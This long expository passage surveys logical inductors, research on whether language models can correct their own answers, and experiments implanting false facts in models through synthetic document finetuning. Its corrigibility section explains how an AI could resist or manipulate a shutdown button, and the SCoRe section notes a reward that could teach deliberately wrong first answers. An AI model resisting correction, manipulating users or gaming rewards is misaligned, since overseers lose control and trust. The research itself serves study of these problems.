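This caution is sensible, but it means that the inductor never becomes certain of some truths. Suppose that a program never stops running and the axioms can't prove it. As the inductor watches the program run for more steps, it will learn not to expect the program to stop within any length of time that it can calculate, but it will never become certain that the program runs for ever. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method is both coherent in the limit and sure to become certain of every general claim once it has seen all the instances.

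Two inductors with the same axioms can also settle on different probabilities for the same undecidable claim. Suppose one inductor ends up giving a probability of 0.7 to a statement b that doesn't appear in the axioms. Swapping b and "not b" everywhere in that inductor's prices produces a new set of prices. The axioms are unchanged by this swap, so every trader that could exploit the new prices has a mirror image that could exploit the old ones. The new prices therefore also belong to a logical inductor, but it ends up giving b a probability of 0.3. Both inductors are coherent in the limit, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't require either to move towards the other.

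### How long it takes

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They don't give its running time, which depends on details they leave open. As they describe it, the program searches for prices by testing each candidate list against every combination of true and false for the claims the firm trades that day. With 138 claims, testing a single list would require the same 3.5 × 10^41 checks that Cherniak's imaginary computer could not complete.

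A faster algorithm would not remove the more basic problem, which is that nobody can calculate how long an inductor will take to correct a given belief. Suppose that a program could calculate, for any claim φ and any margin ε, a day after which φ would always cost more than 1 − ε if it were provable. That program could be used to find out whether any claim is provable, by running two searches at once:

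1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin ε, and a day later than the one calculated for it, on which φ costs 1 − ε or less.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If φ isn't provable, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. Either way, the program determines whether φ is provable. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide in general what is provable in arithmetic, so no program can calculate these waiting times.

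The definition of a logical inductor doesn't set a deadline for resolving simpler conflicts either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its prices to zero on the 23rd day. The same is true if the prices are set to zero on each of the first billion days, because a finite number of bad days can cost the reasoner only a finite amount of money. An observer therefore couldn't tell whether a reasoner was a logical inductor from whether it contradicted itself during a billion days.

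This makes the result less useful for predicting what actual minds do. It does show that a program can provably clear all the contradictions from its beliefs about mathematics in the limit. But its designers built that program around the machinery Grace said an agent would need in order to reform, which notices incoherence and makes changes. The theorems don't show that a system trained to do something else would develop such machinery, or that it would remove any particular conflict within its lifetime.

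### Beliefs without preferences

Nothing in a logical inductor corresponds to a goal. The traders make and lose money, but their accounts only serve to find errors in the prices. The inductor doesn't use its beliefs to choose anything, which Garrabrant and colleagues list among its drawbacks. It doesn't even decide which questions are worth thinking about.

An agent with goals could use a logical inductor as a source of beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes one possible use, in programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. If it can almost prove this, it treats the opponent the same as any other whose cooperation it can't prove. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent will cooperate" and adjust it as the search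 for a proof continued. The agent would still need a rule for acting on that probability, and something to gain from cooperation.

Two agents could share an inductor, and so agree about every theorem and probability, while pursuing opposite goals. Their disagreement would not make the prices inconsistent, and no trader could profit from it. The theorems also don't cover conflicts among a single agent's values. The man with two conflicting beliefs about lying could use an inductor to confirm that they conflict. But if the axioms don't settle which belief is correct, the inductor's prices will come to reflect the conflict without determining which one he should give up.

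## Language models checking their own answers

A logical inductor finds its mistakes because its designers included traders that search for them. Language models have no such part, but anyone can ask one to check its answer. Intrinsic self-correction is any correction the model then makes without information about whether its answer was right, either from the request or from a tool, test result, person or second model.

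### The experiments of 2023

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models gave better answers after criticising their first ones. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still improved without outside help. They had four models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

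| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Maths | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Common sense | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 | Maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
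| Llama-2 | Common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every score was lower after two reviews than before the first. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions from each set, so GPT-4-Turbo's final losses of about a point could be chance, but Llama-2's losses of more than 25 points are too large to be chance.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it made a right one wrong more often than it corrected a wrong one. It did much worse on common-sense questions, where the wrong options are usually related to the question, and being asked to find problems may have pushed it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the request on two of the models, and none raised either model's score above that of its first answers. They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was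 correct.

### Where the earlier gains came from

Some earlier experiments used the answer key to decide when the model should stop reviewing its answer. If the first answer was right, the model never reviewed it, so reviewing could not lower the score. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key this way, GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

Most of that rise takes no skill at reviewing. Each question has five options. Suppose a program uses the answer key to identify wrong answers, replaces each with a random guess among the other four options, and guesses again among the remaining three if the first guess is wrong. On average, it would correct half of the wrong answers, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

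Another gain came from a vague first instruction. In one task, a model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first instruction did not make clear that it had to use all of them, but the request for a review did. GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after reviewing. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first instruction, the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and reviewing reduced this to 75.1%.

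They also tested a method in which three copies of a model criticise one another's answers. It scored 83.0% on the maths problems using nine answers per problem, while a simple majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Since then, anyone claiming that review helps has had to show that it works better than using the same computing power for more attempts.

### Fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

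Whether a review helps depends on the share of wrong answers it fixes, the share of right answers it spoils, and how many answers were right to begin with. For example, a reviewer that fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones would change a set of 100 answers as follows.

| | 50 right at the start | 95 right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 15 | 1.5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2.5 | 4.75 |
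| Right after the review | 62.5 | 91.75 |

The same reviewer adds 12.5 points in one case and loses 3.25 in the other. If a is the starting accuracy, f the share fixed and s the share spoiled, the new accuracy is

a + f(1 − a) − sa.

Review raises a model's accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below f / (f + s), where f is the share of wrong answers the reviewer fixes and s is the share of right answers it spoils. With f at 0.30 and s at 0.05, that threshold is about 86%. To help a model that is right 95% of the time, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 1.6% of its right answers.

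If the two rates stay the same, repeated reviews move the score towards 86% from above or below. A model that starts at 95% falls to 91.75% and then to 89.6%. GPT-4's scores on the maths problems fell similarly, from 95.5% to 91.5% to 89.0%, although other pairs of rates would produce a similar fall. A model with a higher starting score can therefore lose more from reviewing its answers, even if it is no worse at reviewing them.

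### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train a model to fix more of its wrong answers and spoil fewer of its right ones. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's outputs according to how well they score. They began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems. When they told it "There might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct any errors, its score fell to 41.4%, because it fixed about 10% of its wrong answers but spoiled 30% of its right ones.

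Training the model on examples of good corrections helped little. It learned to fix the mistakes in those examples, but training also changed which mistakes it made, and it was worse at fixing the new ones. It also learned to leave most answers unchanged. In one version, 55.0% of its first answers were right, and no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong on the second attempt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a similar result. A model can earn full reward on its training problems by giving a wrong answer and then correcting it, or by giving the right answer and then repeating it. The second habit is easier to learn, but it doesn't help when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong.

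SCoRe trains the model in two stages to prevent this.

1. The first stage rewards only the second answer, and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those it gave before training. The model goes on making its usual mistakes, so it can earn more only by fixing them.
2. The second stage rewards both answers, and adds a bonus to the second of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

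*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) re-ran the method on two models with α set to 10. The second answer scores 11 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −10 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

The bonus might teach a model to get its first answers wrong, because a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 11 in total, while two right answers score only 2. This doesn't seem to have happened on the maths problems, where 60.0% of first answers were right whether or not Kumar and colleagues included the bonus.

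After training, the model's score rose from 60.0% to 64.4% when it reviewed its answers. In one problem, it had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first worked out the product, 192, and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On review, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. This gave a product of 24, and the model correctly found the remainder to be 3.

Most of the improvement, though, came from spoiling fewer right answers. After training, the model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%, and spoiled 2.3% of its right ones, down from 30%. Reviewing its answers had lowered its score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Spoiling fewer answers accounted for 14.4 points of that 15.6-point improvement. In computer programming, most of the gain came from fixing mistakes instead. Another Gemini model trained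 in the same way fixed 32% of its faulty programs, up from 17%.

SCoRe also did better than simply making more attempts. With a limit of 32 answers per maths problem, a vote over 32 independent answers improved accuracy by 7.4%, while a vote over 16 answers, each reviewed once, improved it by 10.5%.

The trained model corrects itself without outside help, but it learned to do so from problems with known correct answers. The method is therefore hard to apply to conflicting preferences, which have no such answers.

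### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "wait"

SCoRe rewards corrections directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its model R1-Zero had started re-checking its work without any such reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems in subjects such as maths and coding. It rewarded only a correct final answer and the required layout, and left the reasoning to the model. During training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

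During training, the responses of DeepSeek's model grew much longer, and partway through, the model suddenly began to write "wait" more often when it went back over its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders something. DeepSeek presents the re-checking as one cause of the model's better scores.

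R1-Zero's accuracy and re-checking rose together during training, but re-checking may not explain the gain in accuracy. The same training may have taught the model to choose better methods from the start. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response, and both accuracy and response length jumped. This suggests that the extra room helped, but R1-Zero could have used it for longer calculations or other methods as well as for checking. In the example that DeepSeek published, the model stops partway through solving an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again, but its first step is again to square both sides.

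Some of the checking in models' written reasoning clearly has no effect. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* describes a 2025 study that compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models and found that the models often re-checked claims they had already verified. It also describes a study in which reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering, such as R1-Zero) criticised their own work and then repeated the same error. In another study, some models expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a confident final answer.

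### Detecting, locating and fixing an error

Models sometimes correct an answer without first detecting that something is wrong or locating the mistake. In one of the maths problems used by Huang and colleagues, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18. When asked to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had been wrong to say that Christina needs 0.75 bags per guest, which was the one part it had copied correctly from the question. It then solved the problem again and got the right answer, $24.

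*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and correction separately. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions, asking in one test whether the solution was correct and testing in another whether the model could correct it.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
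| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% |

Claude fixed almost three times as many errors as it recognised, presumably by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors but fixed few of them. That 82% may not reflect good judgement, because Li didn't report how often the models rejected their correct solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would reach 100%. For the same reason, the last column doesn't show whether a review would have raised any model's score.

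Li also asked the models to say where each mistake was, and then gave them their own guesses as hints. The two weaker models fixed about half as many errors with these hints as without them. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with them and five without. The weaker models may have done worse because their guesses were wrong. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) says earlier work found that models could repair a mistake when told where it was, but could not find it themselves.

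Li emphasises that the strongest model fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make arithmetic slips that are easy to fix.

The data barely support the result, let alone the explanation. DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors, and fixing three more would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. None of the three was among the strongest models available in January 2026.

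The explanation also fits poorly with Claude's results. By Li's count, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 37% of Claude's and 22% of DeepSeek's. If deeper errors are harder to fix, Claude should have fixed a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did, but it fixed a slightly larger share. The counts are doubtful, because the models classified their own errors and were not good at finding them.

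A simpler explanation is selection, since a model that solves 94% of the problems fails only on those that are hardest for it or where the answer key is wrong. If 1% of the key were wrong, that could account for 5 of DeepSeek's 30 errors, which reviewing the answers would not fix. A fairer test would compare the models on problems that all three had failed.

### The same error under another name

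Models often miss errors in their own work that they would notice in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error in two places. When the user asked what 1 + 1 is and added that the answer is 3, the model corrected it to 2. When Tsui instead put "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there without correcting the error.

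Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (share corrected as the model's own) / (share corrected as the user's).

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Tsui separately tested Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, and found a blind spot of 41.4%.

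These models must have known enough to correct the errors, because they corrected them when a user seemed to have made them. Tsui found that adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This is better evidence that re-checking can improve answers than R1-Zero's increasing use of "wait", because Tsui added the word and observed the effect. Tsui's result doesn't show how much of R1-Zero's improvement came from re-checking.

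Tsui thinks the blind spot arises because ordinary chatbots are trained mostly on finished answers. In most of the training collections Tsui examined, the typical example contained no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". Typical examples from two collections written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 such phrases. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

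Planted errors make the problem look easier than it is. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made naturally as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to recognise the rest. If an answer is wrong because of a false belief in the model's weights, the model may rely on the same belief when it reviews the answer.

Tsui's two versions differ in whether the model is expected to reply, as well as in whose error it is. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has already answered. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by asking for a check in every case. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to identify any result that looked wrong. In some versions they also repeated the step word for word, labelled as a message from the user, the output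 of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. They tested each model on 30 problems where it had failed to correct the planted step without being told to check. The table shows how often some of the models explicitly rejected the step in maths problems.

| Model | In its own reasoning only | Under the most effective label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 70% (memory) |
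| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |
| Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model | 53% | 83% (memory) |
| gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model | 77% | 93% (user or memory) |

When Chen and colleagues repeated the step inside the model's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 7 points, so the attention drawn by repetition can explain only part of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-72B, setting the repeated step apart with a meaningless tag raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and labelling it as memory raised it to 70%. So the models benefited both from having the step singled out and from seeing it attributed to something else.

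The labels hardly changed how often the models' final answers were right. A model would often work out 5 × 16 again, get 80 and reach the right answer without mentioning the earlier 96, which left two contradictory results in its reasoning. Whether the model appears to have corrected itself therefore depends on whether one checks only its answer or looks for an explicit correction.

### Which tasks benefit from review

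Huang and colleagues had mostly tested questions where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) added tasks where checking is much easier. In one, a model must choose which statements in a logical formula are true and which are false so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution may mean searching a table like the one Cherniak's imaginary computer could not finish, but checking a proposed solution takes only one line of the table.

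The next table compares this task with a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. For each model, it shows the share of wrong answers that the review corrected and the share of right answers that the review changed to wrong ones, calculated from the results of Stav and colleagues.

| Model | Formulas: fixed | Formulas: spoiled | Reasoning: fixed | Reasoning: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
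| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57% | under 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

Every model improved on the formulas, and Mistral's score rose from 35% to 65%. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviews with an equal number of fresh attempts, so some of this gain could come from having a second try. But Mistral changed few right answers to wrong ones. If it had started again each time, with a 35% chance of success, it would have lost many of those right answers, so it must have been able to tell which solutions worked.

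On the reasoning questions, the scores of Mistral and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by about a point or less after reviewing, while the other three models gained between one and six points. Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easy answers were to check in each part of the larger question set from which these questions came. Reviewing tended to help more on the parts rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), and helped little or not at all on tasks such as recommending a film.

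Reconsidering did the clearest harm in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead another to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models scored slightly higher after reviewing. Many clues are reasonable, so a model that treats a request to reconsider as a request for a different clue will discard good ones.

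### Reasoning models

Asking reasoning models to check their answers should help less if they already check their work before answering. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 correction methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* and concluded that reasoning models gained little from them. Their main example was DeepSeek-V3, which they counted as a reasoning model because DeepSeek had trained it partly on R1's output. But QwQ, a model built for reasoning, improved considerably on most of their tests.

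The largest gains reported for models in general also call for caution. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one method of unaided review raised the average score from 19% to 41%. These questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The starting score was lower than that, which suggests that something other than reasoning went wrong in the first answers, perhaps their format.

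The newest reasoning model in these experiments is Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Reviewing its answers raised its score from 97% to 100% on the formulas and from 84.0% to 85.1% on the multiple-choice reasoning questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that it had little room to improve, or that it had already corrected itself while reasoning. The rates at which review fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones also limit the gain. If those rates are 25% and 3.5%, a model stops improving once it scores about 88%, and this one started at 84%.

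Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier reasoning model, got 34.2% of expert-level questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam right at first and 35.4% after reviewing its answers. The review fixed 16% of its wrong answers but made 27% of its right ones wrong. A lack of room for improvement can't explain the small gain, because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong.

Reasoning models seem better at noticing planted errors. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false step every time, including when it appeared only in R1's own reasoning. But the errors were arithmetic, which a model can find by redoing the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not check its answers on Humanity's Last Exam as easily.

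## False facts implanted in language models

A model that has learned something false may rely on it again when it checks its answer. Yudkowsky has argued that a capable mind would still have trouble keeping some false beliefs, because they would conflict with too much else it knows. He imagines a system that has learned the general rules of addition from many arithmetic problems. Its trainers then try to make it believe, as a single exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. They may succeed on the problems they train it on, but he expects the system not to apply the exception to problems that look very different.

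Ordinary experience would be evidence against the belief. If the system empties two bags of 222 screws each into a box and counts them, it gets 444, and any process that corrects its failed predictions will push it towards that answer.

The system could also find the mistake without counting anything. By the usual rules 222 + 222 is 444, so the exception implies that

444 = 555.

If 444 = 555, subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number then shows that the number equals 0, so a system that accepted every consequence of its belief could no longer do arithmetic. If the system didn't notice the problem, the people and programs it worked with probably would, for example when it sent one of them an invoice.

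### What would keep the belief in place

To preserve the belief, the trainers would have to block all of these routes. The system would have to ignore its count of the screws while still learning from other counts. It would have to keep the exception separate from the rest of arithmetic, which means recognising it in other forms, such as 2 × 222 or 221 + 223. It would need an answer for anyone who objected. These protections would be odd features of its thinking, so a system that examined its own reasoning would also need something to stop it from removing them.

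The system could satisfy its trainers more easily by learning that people expect to hear 555 when they ask this one question, and using 444 for everything else. It would then pass any test that only asked the question, but it would not plan with the false sum. A good test of whether a system believes something false therefore has to check how the system uses it.

In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky accepted that someone could write a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. He said they would need a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that actually work. His argument is about what happens when developers don't have such a textbook.

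### From arithmetic to deference

Yudkowsky uses the sum as an analogy for corrigibility. He thinks trainers who want a capable AI to accept correction are asking for a similar exception to its general skill at pursuing goals. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the reasoning from online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. An AI that wants to fill the world with titanium cubes will expect fewer cubes if someone changes what it wants, so it has a reason to resist the change. The same is true of almost any goal. Capable planners are also good at getting around obstacles, including people who try to correct them.

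The material uses a shutdown button to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an AI has one scale for how well it follows instructions and another for how cleanly it shuts down, and the button should switch it from the first to the second. If the AI cares only about the first scale until someone presses the button, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

Its designers could instead give it a single goal that uses the first scale if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. The AI will then favour whichever outcome it expects to score higher on. If it expects 10 points from working and 6 from shutting down, it will try to stop people from pressing the button. If a setback reduces the 10 to 3, it will try to get someone to press it. The designers could rescale the points to make the two options equal, but this works only until the next setback.

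Another fix in effect makes the AI plan as if nobody could ever press the button. This false belief gives the AI a reason to arrange for every setback to frighten the user into pressing the button. Since it believes that presses can't happen, it concludes that setbacks can't happen either. The paper says it is as hard to injure an AI's steering as to injure its probabilities.

This last design does contain a false belief, but deference in general need not. Counting can refute the claim that 222 + 222 = 555, but no observation could show "Let people correct you" to be false, because it is a disposition rather than a claim. An AI could know that its user is about to press the button, that this will stop it from finishing its work, and that it could prevent the press, and still do nothing. Similarly, a chess player who could win by moving a piece while his opponent is out of the room can choose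 not to without being mistaken about chess.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument can survive this objection. In that version, deference conflicts with the AI's other aims rather than with the facts, so the strength of the conflict depends on those aims. The answer 555 conflicts with arithmetic whatever a system wants, but an AI that wanted above all to leave certain decisions to its user would have no such conflict to remove. The analogy also makes the doubtful assumption that a mind can discover a wrong goal much as it discovers a wrong sum.

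### Implanting 24 false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They grouped the facts into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's original training, which ended earlier |
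| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues' most successful method was synthetic document finetuning, further training of a model on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised examples of each. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the trained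 model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.

Two other methods served as comparisons. One told the model the false fact in its instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The other directly edited the weights that seemed to link a subject to a fact about it.

They wanted to measure "belief depth", meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They checked whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true facts.

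Another of the 24 facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. Besides asking the model about cakes, Slocum and colleagues had it write code for a smart oven, asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and asked it to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second language model then judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded answers that could fit either.

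After synthetic document finetuning, models usually used the implanted facts in practical tasks, except for the egregious ones. The facts also affected answers to questions several steps removed from them. The models were therefore doing more than giving the expected reply to one question, unlike the system that answers 555 and plans with 444. The facts carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

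The results for facts after the cutoff are less impressive than they look. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted claims that these events had not happened. The original model often gave answers that fitted these claims before any extra training, because the events were unlikely.

When the researchers still used 40,000 documents but made them less varied by generating them from fewer distinct prompts, the models answered direct questions about the fact much as before but used it less in related tasks. The most deeply held falsehoods were therefore those that training had connected to many other beliefs. This illustrates Olsson's point that a set of beliefs can support one another and still be false.

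### Challenging the implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues next told the models that they had just been trained on something false, and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced the models' agreement with the implanted facts only slightly. Given the same warning, models that had only read the false fact in their instructions abandoned it much more often.

In one case, the documents said that Kansas voted in August 2022 to remove abortion rights from the state constitution, by 52% to 48%. Voters actually rejected the change by 59% to 41%. Even after the warning, the trained model answered that the change had passed. When the researchers asked it to find what was false in a text giving the wrong result, it objected confusedly to a detail about a six-week abortion ban and again concluded that the change had passed.

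In another test, a second language model tried over four turns of conversation to talk the trained model out of its belief. The trained models mostly kept their implanted beliefs in this test too, and often tried to persuade their opponent. But the opponent's arguments were not always good. In the published debate about Kansas, it kept insisting that such a narrow victory could not have had such immediate legal effects. A model could reasonably reject that argument, because a vote of 52% to 48% is still a victory and the opponent never said that the real vote had gone the other way.

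The models also kept most of their beliefs when Slocum and colleagues confronted them with outside facts that contradicted the implanted ones. They tended to reply that the matter required a "nuanced understanding", without explaining how both sets of facts could be true. A model that does this has stopped treating the conflict as a problem but has not removed it.

A full and authoritative account of the truth worked better. When the researchers made it appear that the model had searched the web and found the correct version of events, its agreement with the implanted fact fell substantially. However, a similar page persuaded the original model of the false version about as easily. The correction therefore shows that models defer to what they find in a search, and is little evidence that they recognised their own mistake.

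To test whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the false facts, Slocum and colleagues put the models in situations where acting on a falsehood would cause real harm. A model instructed to pretend that a fact was true often stopped pretending in these situations. The models trained on documents were much more likely to keep treating the subtle and before-cutoff facts as true.

### Why the blatant falsehoods were weaker

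The egregious facts did worse on most of these tests. A warning at the top of every training document that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false also weakened the egregious facts. It barely affected the other grades, even though, when asked, the same models could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy.

During this kind of training, software adjusts the model's weights to make the words of each document more likely. Nothing requires the model to decide first whether the document is credible, so its ability to detect falsehoods doesn't protect it if the training never uses that ability. Only a stronger measure worked against every grade of falsehood. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the false fact was true, and then removed those instructions. The model went back to giving the correct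 answer.

Training implanted a false claim more successfully when the original model had assigned it a higher probability relative to the true one. This relative probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. Training on a larger number of different documents could partly make up for implausibility. With 40,000 documents, a model's answers fitted one of the egregious facts 80% of the time, compared with 50% for 2,000 documents and the same total amount of training. More plausible facts needed fewer documents, usually between 2,000 and 10,000.

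These results partly support Yudkowsky's argument. Beliefs that conflict with more of what a model knows are harder to implant and easier to dislodge. But his argument implies that a capable mind will get rid of such beliefs, and even the egregious ones often remained until somebody asked the right question.

### Reasoning for longer

If false beliefs last only because models reason too little, more reasoning should weaken them. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with two from each of the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff grades. They asked the model to think critically about each question and to look for contradictions with its other knowledge.

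The researchers varied how much the model thought in four ways. They asked for between 0 and 30 steps of reasoning, gave instructions that called for increasingly rigorous analysis, asked the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens. None of these consistently reduced its agreement with the false facts.

The model's reasoning sometimes included the true claim and then rejected it. In one example, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but concluded that 450°F was best. The reasoning switched from one claim to the other partway through in at most 10% of cases. These switches tended to be towards the truth when the implanted falsehood was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was more plausible, so resolving the conflict sometimes made the model less accurate.

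Reasoning beyond about 1,200 tokens, or perhaps 900 words, didn't help because the model started repeating itself. The best reasoning models of 2026 can work on a problem for far longer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. A model trained to question its firm beliefs might get different results from the same amount of thinking.

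Making the model larger didn't help either. In tests on several families of models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, the larger ones agreed with the implanted facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the largest model adopted them most strongly. The researchers attribute this to larger models learning more from the same documents. If so, greater capability makes a model better at both absorbing falsehoods and spotting them, and in these experiments the first effect was at least as large as the second.

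The experiments still differ in an important way from Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which the system keeps learning, so every box of screws it counts would weaken its belief. Llama's weights stayed fixed after training, so counterarguments in one conversation could not weaken its belief at the start of the next. Also, none of the implanted facts was as basic as addition, which a model uses in many tasks unrelated to arithmetic lessons.

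### Does the model register the falsehood?

A model's output might affirm an implanted fact that the model still represents internally as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with probes, simple statistical classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts outside the egregious grade, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original truth as false.

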